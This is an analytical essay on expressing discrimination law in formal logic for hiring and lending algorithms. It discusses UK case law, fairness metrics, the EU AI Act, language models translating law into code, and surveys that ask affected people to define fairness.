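The other dispute was about whom to compare. The Prison Service paid chaplains more the longer they had served, and had given Muslim chaplains salaried posts only since 2002. In April 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. An appeal tribunal compared only chaplains who had started since 2002 and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the comparison must include everyone the pay scheme affects, which made G true. In logical terms, the judges disagreed about the range of x. Mr Naeem, the imam who brought the claim, still lost because an employment tribunal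 had found the scheme justified during the Prison Service's move to a shorter pay scale.

Since January 2024, the claimant no longer has to belong to the disadvantaged group. If the hiring tool rejects a man because of a career break, he can complain under section 19A of the Equality Act that the rule disadvantages women, provided that he suffers substantively the same disadvantage. S must hold for the group in the comparison, but not necessarily for the claimant.

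### Direct discrimination and exact proxies

An employer discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The formula has two predicates, T for the less favourable treatment and B for the link to the characteristic:

Dir ↔ T ∧ B

The formal definition of direct discrimination has no "not justified" condition (¬J), because an employer cannot defend direct discrimination as proportionate unless the characteristic is age. The Equality Act 2010 does contain specific exceptions, such as for some insurance decisions based on reliable actuarial data. Motive is also irrelevant. If a hiring tool rejects a woman it would have shortlisted with the "male" box ticked, that is direct discrimination even if the purpose was benevolent.

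Removing a protected characteristic from a system's inputs may not prevent direct discrimination. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that British courts also find direct discrimination when a criterion is an exact proxy for a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people past state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords treated pension age as a proxy for sex.

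Sargeant and Magnusson define an exact proxy as a feature with an "exact correspondence" to the protected one. The natural formula is ∀x (Q(x) ↔ S(x)), where Q is the proxy and S the protected feature, but their examples do not satisfy it. Many men had also reached pension age, so having reached it matched sex only among people aged 60 to 64. Pregnancy, another example, implies being a woman, but most women are not pregnant at any given time. The weaker formula ∀x (Q(x) → S(x)) covers pregnancy but also admits coincidences. If three people fail a test and all three happen to be women, "failed the test" implies "woman", but no court would call the test a proxy for sex on that basis. Courts seem to require a correspondence that follows from law or biology, which neither formula expresses.

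An exact proxy that depends on the law can stop being exact when the law changes. Marriage once counted as an exact proxy for heterosexual orientation, but it no longer can because same-sex couples can now marry.

If a feature matches sex exactly, a company that penalizes it has no general defence. If it matches for 95% of people, the claim becomes one of indirect discrimination, and the company may justify the rule. Few features in a large set of CVs match sex exactly, so most disputes about hiring tools would probably concern indirect discrimination.

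Section 14 of the Act would allow claims of direct discrimination based on two characteristics together, such as age and sex, but it has never come into force. Sargeant and Magnusson cite it as part of the rule against direct discrimination. The older women whom the hiring tool shortlists at a rate of 30% would therefore have to base a direct claim on their age or their sex.

### Seymour-Smith: one gap, two readings

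In 1985 the British government made employees wait two years before they could claim unfair dismissal. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, who lost their jobs in 1991 after about fifteen months, argued that the rule indirectly discriminated against women, because fewer women than men stayed with an employer for two years. The European Court of Justice set out the legal test in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), and the House of Lords applied it in *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000).

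These are the figures for 1985:

| | Men | Women | Difference | Smaller rate divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the two-year condition | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 points | 0.89 |
| Did not meet it | 22.6% | 31.1% | 8.5 points | 0.73 |

As with shortlisting and rejection, the two rows have the same difference but different ratios. The rule would pass the four-fifths standard on the first row and fail it on the second. Lord Slynn, one of the five judges in the House of Lords, gives the second ratio as 3:2, but 31.1 divided by 22.6 is 1.38, which is nearer to 4:3.

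The gap can also seem large or small depending on whether one counts people. The workforce in the figures had 18.73 million members, 39% of them women. The Court of Appeal noted that about 370,000 fewer women met the condition than predicted. That is close to the shortfall when women's rate is compared with the rate for the whole workforce. Compared with the men's rate, the shortfall would be about 620,000.

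G was worded differently at the time. The test was whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men could meet the condition. The parties before the European Court of Justice proposed three interpretations. The two women argued that any difference that was more than minimal was enough if the statistics were reliable and covered the whole workforce. The British government wanted a marked difference. The European Commission wanted a statistically significant one, which is easy to meet in data on a national workforce.

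The court kept the phrase "considerably smaller" and gave no number. It held that the 1985 figures did not, on their face, show a considerably smaller percentage. But it added that a smaller gap might also point to discrimination if it stayed much the same for many years, and left that judgment to the national court. It recommended comparing those who met the condition and those who did not, but discussed only those who did.

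The House of Lords therefore had to consider how the gap developed:

| Year | Men who met the condition | Women who met it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 |
| 1987 | 75.3% | 67.1% | 8.2 | 0.89 |
| 1989 | 72.0% | 63.8% | 8.2 | 0.89 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 | 0.95 |

Lord Slynn, with Lord Steyn agreeing, found no considerable disparity. The ratio had risen slightly by 1991, and he thought it would be odd if a rule that did not discriminate in 1985 began to do so once women's position had improved. Lord Nicholls called the figures "borderline country" but could not dismiss a steady gap across the entire labour force over seven years. He wrote that his impression differed from that of the majority, but Lord Goff and Lord Jauncey agreed with him, so his view prevailed by three to two.

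On Lord Nicholls's reading, a smaller gap can satisfy G if it has lasted longer. A gap g that has lasted for time t satisfies G if g ≥ θ(t), where the threshold θ falls as t grows. The judges never gave θ a value. They also accepted that the law does not require a rule to have exactly the same impact on both sexes, whereas under the worst-case fuzzy definition in Product logic, every gap fails once s is above 0.

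All five judges nevertheless found for the government. Lords Slynn and Steyn held that G was false, while the other three held that G and J were both true. The lower courts had asked for proof that the two-year rule created jobs, and there was none. The European Court of Justice set an easier test for governments, under which the state must show that it could reasonably consider the means suitable for a legitimate aim, though "mere generalisations" are not enough. The government only just met this test, with surveys in which small percentages of employers said that dismissal law might discourage them from hiring. A private company faces a stricter test, that its means be appropriate and reasonably necessary, so the interpretation of J depends on who made the rule.

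Lord Nicholls added that a rule can be lawful at first and become unlawful later if the harm persists but the expected benefits do not appear. He was writing about governments, but the same reasoning suggests that an employer should keep checking a hiring tool after its launch.

From 2000, EU directives replaced the comparison of proportions with a test of "particular disadvantage", and British law followed. In *Essop*, Lady Hale found it inconceivable that the later wordings were meant to narrow the protection. A gap that satisfied the old test should therefore satisfy the new one. The hiring tool's gap of 15 points is nearly twice the gap in *Seymour-Smith*, so if there were enough applicants, the company would probably have to rely on J.

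### True risk and estimated risk

Courts accept some differences between groups as real and relevant. A statistical model, however, only estimates each person's risk, and its estimates can be less accurate for one group than for another. Sargeant and Magnusson base their formal account of British law on this distinction.

In decision theory, a decision-maker such as a lender combines the probability that an applicant will repay with the value it places on each outcome, and takes the action with the best expected result. The applicant's sex can affect either the probability estimate or the values. A lender that requires a 95% chance of repayment from women and 90% from men applies different values to the two groups. A lender that uses the same cut-off for everyone may still have a model that underestimates women's chance of repaying.

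For the second problem, Sargeant and Magnusson define the estimation error for person i as the estimated probability minus the true one:

εᵢ = p̂(yᵢ | xᵢ) − p(yᵢ | xᵢᵗʳᵘᵉ)

Here y is the outcome, x is the information the model has, and xᵗʳᵘᵉ is the information that really determines the risk, some of which nobody may have recorded. They then divide a person's features into protected ones, x_p, and legitimate ones, x_l, such as income and debts. Conditional estimation parity requires that

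E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

where E is the average. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average error must be the same for every protected group. By contrast, conditional statistical parity requires the average estimate to be the same.

Suppose a bank considers equal numbers of men and women with the same income and debts. These are average probabilities of repayment:

| Case | True (men, women) | Estimated (men, women) | Error (men, women) | Conditional statistical parity | Conditional estimation parity |
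|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0, −0.10 | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0, 0 | Fails | Holds |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85 | −0.05, +0.05 | Holds | Fails |

Cases 1 and 2 have identical estimates, so an auditor who sees only the model's output cannot tell them apart. In case 3, the bank has forced the estimates to be equal, which disadvantages men. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that forcing parity where groups truly differ, as with age in some financial services, can harm the protected group and may itself be unlawful.

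Nobody can observe one person's true probability of repaying, but the average of that probability over a group is the share of the group that repays. A bank that lent to everyone for a while could compare its estimates with actual repayment, separately for men and women with the same legitimate features. Normally a bank learns only whether the people it accepted repay, just as an employer learns only how the people it hired perform. The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of the real one, as when a company uses managers' ratings to represent performance. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest checking whether that mismatch also differs between groups.

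Satisfying the equation does not guarantee that a model is accurate or that its use is lawful. A model that underestimates everyone's risk by 0.3 satisfies it. So does a model that uses sex and estimates risk perfectly for both sexes, but a lender that charged women more on that basis would still be discriminating directly.

"Legitimate" is another predicate that depends on the deployment. A postcode is a legitimate feature for pricing flood insurance, where it indicates terrain, but not for university admission, where it mainly indicates class or race. Hair length may correlate with sex and so with loan repayment, but it has no plausible causal link to default.

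Sargeant and Magnusson apply the account to a decision of Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had refused a man, Person A, credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points based on how common bad credit records were in groups defined by the applicant's gender, first language, age and place of residence. It did not use his income or finances. Women scored higher than men, and Swedish speakers higher than Finnish speakers. A woman with otherwise identical details would have received the credit.

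The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but held that the bank had to assess the individual's own income, assets and credit history, and could not rely solely on the behaviour of other people. It prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine.

In the formalism's terms, the ruling found the bank's target, y, acceptable but not its features, a distinction that a single fairness score would hide. The formalism also shows that the bank could have reduced its estimation error by asking about income and debts, which an audit of approval rates would not have revealed.

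The claim that the bank violated conditional estimation parity is weaker, because nobody measured the errors. Sargeant and Magnusson infer the violation from the tribunal's view that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the language groups. They write that the tribunal likewise considered that gender should not be part of the true process, because EU law prohibits it as a factor in pricing financial services. But if women do repay more often, gender helps to predict repayment whatever the law permits. "True" here means "true and allowed", which makes the equation harder to test. It would be clearer to call the use of gender direct discrimination, which does not depend on estimation error.

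### Can a formula anticipate a court?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) object to encoding these tests at all in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. They argue that EU equality law is contextual by design. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a harm, what evidence is sufficient and how large a disparity must be, so a developer cannot fix the answers in advance. Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues (2023) also argue that the law "is not a decision tree" in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. They compare fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice and find that both rest on normative assumptions that often stay implicit.

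*Seymour-Smith* supports them, because experienced judges split three to two on whether one predicate applied, even though the figures were agreed. Two lower courts had already disagreed about it, and a developer in 1985 could not have looked up the answer.

The predicates are not independent either. In *Essop*, Lady Hale endorsed the point that the less a rule disadvantages a group, the easier it will usually be to justify. A company might be able to justify a convenient but inessential test if it produces a gap of 3 points, but not if the gap is 30. Evaluating G and J separately and joining them with "and" loses this connection. A better formula makes J depend on the size of the gap, as J(g), but someone still has to decide how much justification each size requires.

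Part of the objection does not apply to a formula that leaves its predicates open to interpretation. All five judges in *Seymour-Smith* used the same structure, and writing it down shows where they disagreed. Sargeant and Magnusson likewise propose no numerical threshold for legality. The objection is strongest against software that outputs "lawful" or "unlawful". Still, companies have to choose a design before any court has ruled, and telling them that everything depends on context gives them little guidance.

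Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell offer a way to help judges without replacing them, a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the company with the hiring tool, women are 55 of the 95 people it rejects (58%) and 45 of the 105 it shortlists (43%). The disparity is 15 points. The auditor then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the company has two kinds of vacancy:

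| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's share of the shortlisted | Women's share of the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 33% | 33% |
| Office manager | 12 of 40 | 21 of 70 | 64% | 64% |

Within each vacancy the disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because more women apply for the post that is harder to get. The measure has no threshold, so a judge can consider the figures together with everything else in the case.

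The choice of the "relevant respect" can decide the result. If the tool rejects everyone with a career break, men and women with the same career-break status fare alike. An auditor who conditions on career breaks would therefore find no disparity, even though the women are complaining about the career-break rule. British case law has a principle against this mistake. In the chaplains' case, Lady Hale quoted an earlier judge's remark that the group for comparison should not "incorporate the disputed condition". An auditor can apply this principle by never conditioning on the feature under challenge.

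Conditional demographic disparity is also insensitive to harm to small groups. For example, a tool might reject all 10 minority applicants in a pool of 1,000 and shortlist 500 of the other 990. The minority makes up 2% of the rejected and none of the shortlisted, so the disparity is only 2 points, even though the minority's selection rate is 0% and the other applicants' is 51%. A judge would need to see the selection rates as well as the disparity.

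Statistical tests can help with another question from *Seymour-Smith*, whether the figures cover enough people to be meaningful. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) compares groups using a test that adapts to group size, rather than checking one score against a fixed threshold, and uses Bayesian methods for small samples. It also gives the smallest gap that a sample of a given size could reveal. If that is 20 points for a group of 30 applicants, the absence of a significant gap is very weak evidence that the tool treats them equally.

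### The EU AI Act and its standard on bias

Equality law mostly operates after someone complains. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that developers must meet before they sell a system. It classes software for recruiting and selecting job applicants as high-risk, and Article 10 regulates the data used to train and test such software. Developers must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Developers often have to estimate sensitive information such as ethnicity or do without it, but the Act allows them to process it under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

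Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure or a threshold. Its reference to prohibited discrimination depends on the predicates of equality law, which have no numerical definition, and its own predicates "likely", "appropriate" and "sufficiently" also have none. A developer of the hiring tool could examine selection rates, error rates or estimation errors, and people could still disagree about whether the examination was adequate.

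A technical standard may narrow the choice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. If the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. That presumption applies only to the AI Act, so an applicant could still sue for indirect discrimination over a tool that met the standard.

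The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect on 2 February 2025. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk recruitment software start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Developers should take the deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act, since such amendments change it.

### Machine translation of law into logic

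Lawyers and logicians have written legal formulas by hand since the 1950s, which is slow and expensive. Language models can now draft them in minutes. How often the drafts are right depends heavily on the model and on the kind of law.

Tax forms are a favourable case because each box has a definite value. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had seven models turn American tax forms and their official instructions into programs. They chose forms over statutes partly because forms need much less legal interpretation. They then ran the programs on tax returns prepared by accountants and counted a return as wrong if the program's result was incorrect. In "self-debugging", the model revises its program after seeing test results. The researchers' own method finds the incorrect box and has the model rewrite only that box's function.

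| Model | Wrong returns, single translation | Wrong returns, self-debugging | Wrong returns, box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.5% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5% | 62.5% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a single translation, Claude Opus 5.5 computed 89.3% of the boxes correctly, but nearly half of its returns were wrong because small errors add up. Both ways of using test results helped most models a great deal. Box-by-box repair was far better than self-debugging only for GPT-5.5, and it was worse for three of the others. The percentages for whole returns are all multiples of 2.5, which fits 40 returns and not the 51 the researchers describe, so some cases may be missing from the comparison.

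GPT-6 got 34% of returns wrong when it did not translate the forms into a program, even with access to the web. A correct program therefore helps, but building one this way requires worked examples with known answers, because the repair loop runs until every box matches. Equality law has no comparable set of known answers for "particular disadvantage".

Error rates are higher in wider legal reasoning. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models write code for Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements are consistent, and gave them three attempts to repair code that did not run. Claude reached the wrong classification in 25.5% of cases, GPT in 39.7% and Llama in 63.2%. Some of these failures are programming errors more than legal ones, since 28.7% of Llama's answers were unusable as code or contradicted their own premises.

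Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compare formal translations of legal provisions with one another, so they don't need a reference translation. They had nine models formalize ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the AI Act and the data protection regulation. A solver then searched for the smallest sets of facts for which two formulas produce different results, and a language model turned a selection of these into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

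Suppose one model writes the definition of indirect discrimination as N ∧ G ∧ V ∧ ¬J and another leaves out V. The two formulas disagree only when N and G are true and V and J are false. An example is the candidate in the Home Office case who failed because he went to the wrong place. A lawyer who reads that example can see at once that the second formula is wrong.

Vernie and Grabmair found that formulas with very similar structures gave different results in many cases, so a reviewer who compared only their structures would miss the differences. The method measures disagreement, not error, so it would miss any mistake shared by all nine models. It also relies on a language model to match concepts across formulas, and there is no independent check on those matches.

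Some of the models' disagreements were over unsettled law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, but exempts certain sorting of biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". The models' answers were evenly split on whether the ban covers a police system that categorizes people by race, and legal commentators also disagree.

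## Asking affected people to fix the predicates

Legislators and judges interpret only some of the predicates in a fairness definition. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos propose asking affected people, such as applicants, employees and managers, to interpret the rest. They would answer questions about examples without seeing any logical notation, and their answers would give the degree of discrimination, e, which the formula uses to calculate bias.

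### A questionnaire with invented answers

The proposed questionnaire has three steps:

1. Social scientists show people several possible outcomes, such as which applicants from two groups a tool would hire. For each outcome, people rate how much discrimination they see, from 0 to 1.
2. Experts and participants choose measurable quantities that seem to drive the ratings.
3. Computer scientists fit a function that turns those quantities into a rating. People then look at the function's errors and accept or reject them. If they reject them, the computer scientists retrain the function or choose other quantities.

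The fitted function can then rate outcomes that nobody has seen. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos demonstrate it on five hiring outcomes, but they made up both the outcomes and the ratings, so the example is not evidence of what people think. It uses two quantities:

| 1 minus the impact ratio | Difference between selection rates | Fitted degree of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 points | 1.00 |
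| 100% | 20 points | 0.40 |
| 50% | 25 points | 0.40 |
| 33% | 0 points | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0 points | 0 |

The fitted degree differs from the invented rating only in the 33% row, where the imaginary respondents accept the error. The values printed in that row cannot all be correct, because two rates with a ratio of 67% cannot have a difference of exactly 0.

In one of the two outcomes rated 0.40, the tool hires 20% of one group and nobody from the other. In the second outcome, it hires 50% of one group and 25% of the other. Real respondents might well consider total exclusion worse, but a function fitted to these ratings would treat the two outcomes as equal in every later audit.

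Five examples are also far too few to train the function, a small neural network that apparently has 64 hidden units, which would give it 257 adjustable numbers. For the running example, the two quantities are 25% and 15 points. A straight line between the last row and the 50% row gives a degree of about 0.2, but other functions that fit all five examples could give 0.05 or 0.5. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos check the function on the same five examples, for simplicity, so the check cannot reveal this problem. A real project would need to hold back some rated outcomes for testing. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos leave open how many respondents such a project would need.

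### What 26 people chose for a credit model

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave real people a similar task. They recruited 30 people with no training or professional experience in developing AI models, and met each one individually for nearly two hours. The participants examined a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, trained on the German credit data. Each participant:

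- chose and ranked the features on which the model should not discriminate;
- matched features with one of eight fairness measures, or described a measure of their own;
- set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%.

The researchers analysed the answers of 26 of the 30 participants. They excluded the other four because the study concerned outcomes, and these four cared about which information the model should use to judge whether someone can repay. Their idea of fairness resembles the definitions based on permissible reasons. Excluding them was reasonable for the study, but a bank that did the same with a real panel would discard the views of more than one in eight people.

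The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a measure:

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A custom measure | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Two other measures together | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is the most common measure in the research literature. In the study, counterfactual fairness means only that changing one recorded feature, such as sex, leaves the prediction the same. A hiring tool that does not use an applicant's sex as an input passes this test, so a panel with these preferences might approve a tool that fails the four-fifths rule.

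Twenty participants used different measures for different features, and only six used the same one throughout. Participants averaged about six features each. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, each chosen by 21 participants, but 15 chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone number, which no discrimination law protects. Ten participants changed their priorities before the end of the session, so a panel's answers may depend on when someone asks.

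The accepted deviations for the most common pairs were small:

| Feature and measure | Participants | Average accepted deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Age, counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone, counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependents, conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker, equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with the 10% or 20% that developers usually allow, but the units differ. The 10% limits a difference between groups, and the 20% limits a ratio of selection rates. A 6% deviation from counterfactual fairness means that changing applicants' ages would change the prediction for 6% of them. Participants also did not have to give up accuracy or anything else to choose a strict figure.

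Participants' answers varied widely around the averages. The six answers behind the 4.75% were 0, 0.5, 3, 5, 10 and 10%. For custom measures, the reported figures ranged from 0.5% to 40%. The participant who accepted 40% for the purpose of the loan also accepted 40% for gender, which suggests that this person was lenient in general more than about loan purpose in particular.

Strict limits also require a lot of data. Among applicants employed for more than four years, the model gave a good rating to 74 of 81 men and 14 of 15 women, a gap of two points. If it had given one fewer woman a good rating, the gap would have been nearly five points, above a 3.5% limit.

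This was a small qualitative study of one lending scenario. Of the 26 participants, 18 were aged 20 to 30, and 25 had a degree. Luo and colleagues therefore emphasize the patterns in how people decided rather than their specific choices. Participants also did not always fully understand the definitions. One thought that a model satisfying either counterfactual fairness or consistency would also satisfy the other. But a lender that refuses every request above 5,000 marks satisfies counterfactual fairness for sex, while treating requests for 4,999 and 5,001 marks differently.

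### Who writes the questions

Gibin and colleagues compared the views of experts and lay people. They interviewed 29 experts, mostly social scientists and computer scientists. They also collected 171 complete survey responses and held six workshops. The survey and workshops involved people at risk of discrimination, including migrants and women at risk of social exclusion.

Everyone wanted less discrimination but had different concerns about how to achieve it. Only the lay people asked for flexibility, so that a system could consider personal circumstances. Computer scientists worried about robustness, meaning whether a system copes with unexpected conditions, but lay people did not mention it. Lay people and sociologists wanted a human to make or review the final decision.

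The groups sometimes used the same word for different things. All of them wanted "explainability", but computer scientists often meant an approximate model of how the system behaves, while sociologists and lay people wanted to know what information had led to a decision and what the person affected could do about it.

One expert described a similar conflict in workshops on lending, where lenders wanted AI to be systematic and clients wanted it to be compassionate. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who missed payments during a serious illness. The lenders might consider the decision fair because the same rule applies to everyone, while the clients might consider it unfair because the rule makes no exception for illness.

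Gibin and colleagues argue that power determines whose interpretation the system adopts. Developers and their employers decide who takes part, when and with how much influence, so negotiation tends to favour the already powerful. The researchers want computer scientists, social scientists and lay people to negotiate on equal terms. Their evidence is mainly what the experts said, and they acknowledge that their own concern with power influenced their methods. They did not test whether more equal negotiation would produce different definitions.

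Their procedure for collecting preferences also lets experts control the options. Computer scientists select the applicable measures, social scientists translate them into plain language, and then other people rank them. In one exercise, 48 people ranked four quantities that a system could equalize between groups. For lending, they ranked the true positive rate first, which corresponds to equal opportunity. For identity checks, the true positive rate, the true negative rate and accuracy were all important. Equal rates of favourable decisions mattered less in both cases, which agrees with the credit study. But people could not rank flexibility or human review, because neither was on the list. When Luo and colleagues let people describe their own measures, 22% of the pairs used one.

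Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues, in *AI-fairness*, give affected people a smaller role. In their FairBridge system, experts write a branching questionnaire for managers at the organization developing the AI. The questions help the managers identify job applicants and others the AI affects, but social, ethical and legal experts speak for those people. The managers have the authority to act on their answers. The drawback is that a company with an interest in the verdict also interprets the predicates.

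### When respondents accept a gap

Opinions also depend on what respondents know about the causes of a gap between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) through infra-marginality, the problem that measures such as accuracy can differ between groups because the groups themselves differ. Suppose 5% of one group and 15% of another have cancer. A test that always reports "no cancer" is 95% accurate for the first group and 85% accurate for the second.

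The researchers asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". The survey had 28 questions, which combined seven versions of one fact with four versions of another:

- **Separate accuracy:** how accurate a model was when trained and tested on one race alone. The two figures were unknown, equal or ten points apart.
- **Training data:** how much data each race had. The amounts were unknown or equal, or Race A had three or 20 times as much.

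In each question, respondents rated the fairness of three possible models from 1 to 7. If the separate accuracies were 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, the options were:

1. 88% accuracy for both races;
2. 83% for both;
3. 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate accuracies were equal or unknown, respondents preferred a model that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate accuracies were ten points apart, respondents gave the highest average rating to the model that preserved the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the 83% compromise, but the evidence that they preferred it to a model with 88% accuracy for both races was weaker.

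The ratings depended on how much data each race had. When the race with higher accuracy also had more data, the ratings of the three models did not differ significantly. Respondents may have been less willing to accept a gap that better data collection could close. When that race had less data, the model that preserved the gap was rated higher in most comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this effect the other way round.

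It is strange that anyone would prefer the unequal model to one with 88% accuracy for both races, because the unequal model is ten points less accurate for Race B and no more accurate for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that respondents used the separate accuracies as a reference point. Respondents may also have doubted that a model could reach 88% for both, and so rated how realistic it was rather than how fair. The survey can't distinguish these explanations.

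The respondents were young and mostly familiar with machine learning, because the researchers recruited through a computer science department, student residences and data science groups. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 194 finished it. The researchers then excluded 109 of these for answering too quickly, giving almost the same rating throughout, or answering repeated questions inconsistently. Other questionnaires about degrees of discrimination may have the same problem, since many respondents may not have a stable number to report.

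### Combining three answers

Suppose three people rate the hiring tool's discrimination at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The company uses Łukasiewicz logic and sets s at 0.7, so the tool is completely fair if e is no higher than 0.3. The verdict depends on how the company combines the ratings:

| Method | e | Worst-case bias | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

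Suppose the two low ratings come from managers and the high one from an older woman whom the tool rejected. The median would still be 0.2 if she had answered 0.3 or 1, so it doesn't reflect how much discrimination she sees. The mean does, but the company can dilute her answer by surveying more managers. If ten managers answer 0.1 and she answers 0.9, the mean is only 0.17. With the maximum, her rating counts in full even if she is outnumbered, but one mistaken or hostile respondent can also give any tool a high discrimination score.

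The order of the calculation also affects the result. The company could work out a verdict from each person's rating, which gives 1, 1 and 0.4, and then take the mean. Fair would then be 0.8, compared with 0.9 when the company averages the ratings first.

In Product and Gödel logic, Fair is 0 with all three methods because e is always above 0. But if the ratings were 0, 0 and 0.1, the tool would be completely fair using the median and completely unfair using the mean.

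Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could use the most popular pairs of features and measures, with the most common limit for each. For the six telephone answers, the most common limit is 10%, which is also the most lenient. The researchers warn that popular choices may reflect biases in society. Participants could negotiate instead, but negotiations can deadlock and are hard to run with many people. To satisfy everyone, developers would have to adopt the strictest limit, which is 0% for the telephone.

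Simple yes-or-no answers can also conflict. Suppose a tool counts as unfair if it discriminates and there is no business necessity, and three people vote:

| | Does it discriminate? | Is there a business necessity? | Is it unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third person | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

If the company applies the definition to the majority's answers about the two predicates, the tool counts as unfair, but two of the three people think it is fair. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos collect opinions about predicates, so their method can produce a verdict that most participants reject. Voting directly on the verdict would avoid this, but the company would then have no agreed reasons for the result.

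### What a reported number means

A person who rates discrimination at 0.9 could mean at least three things:

- **A degree of truth:** the outcome is close to a clear case of discrimination.
- **A strength of feeling:** the outcome makes the person very angry.
- **A confidence:** the person is 90% sure that the tool discriminates.

Follow-up questions can help separate these meanings. If the person would change the rating after learning that only 40 people applied, the rating probably reflects confidence. If they would rate the same gap 0.9 for jobs but 0.2 for concert tickets, the rating may reflect how much the outcome matters to them. Social scientists can also describe clear examples of 0, 0.5 and 1 before asking for ratings, so that people use the scale in similar ways.

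How to combine people's answers depends on what the numbers mean. If two people both judge that "the tool discriminates" is true to degree 0.9, a sensible combined degree is 0.9. But suppose each is 90% sure that the tool discriminates, they have independent evidence, and both started from even odds. Together, their evidence makes it about 99% likely that the tool discriminates. Strengths of feeling are harder to combine, because two people who feel equally strongly may give different numbers, such as 0.9 and 0.5.

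Krasanakis and Papadopoulos ask for truth degrees but also describe them as uncertain beliefs, which could encourage respondents to report their confidence instead. Luo and colleagues asked how much unfairness people would tolerate, which is a limit for e rather than a value of e. Tong and colleagues collected fairness ratings from 1 to 7. A researcher could convert a rating of 5 into 0.67, but only by assuming that the steps on the scale are equal.

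### Legal minimums

A panel's preferences cannot override legal rights. Five of the 26 participants in the credit study did not select gender, but a British lender must comply with the Equality Act whatever its customers prefer. Similarly, a hospital could not defend a test that is less accurate for one race simply by citing a survey in which most people accepted the gap, because a court would want to know whether the hospital could justify it.

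The law can also limit how strict a panel may be, since a company that adds women to a shortlist just to equalize the rates may be unlawfully discriminating against men.

The company should therefore keep legal advice separate from the panel's ratings. If a lawyer rates the risk of unlawful discrimination at 0.9 and two panel members rate discrimination at 0.1, the mean is 0.37, which hides the lawyer's warning and mixes a probability with truth degrees. A safer rule is

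Acceptable ↔ L ∧ P

where L means that the tool's use is lawful and P means that the tool meets the panel's definition of fairness. The panel can then reject a lawful tool but cannot approve an unlawful one. L still needs interpretation, but the panel does not provide it.

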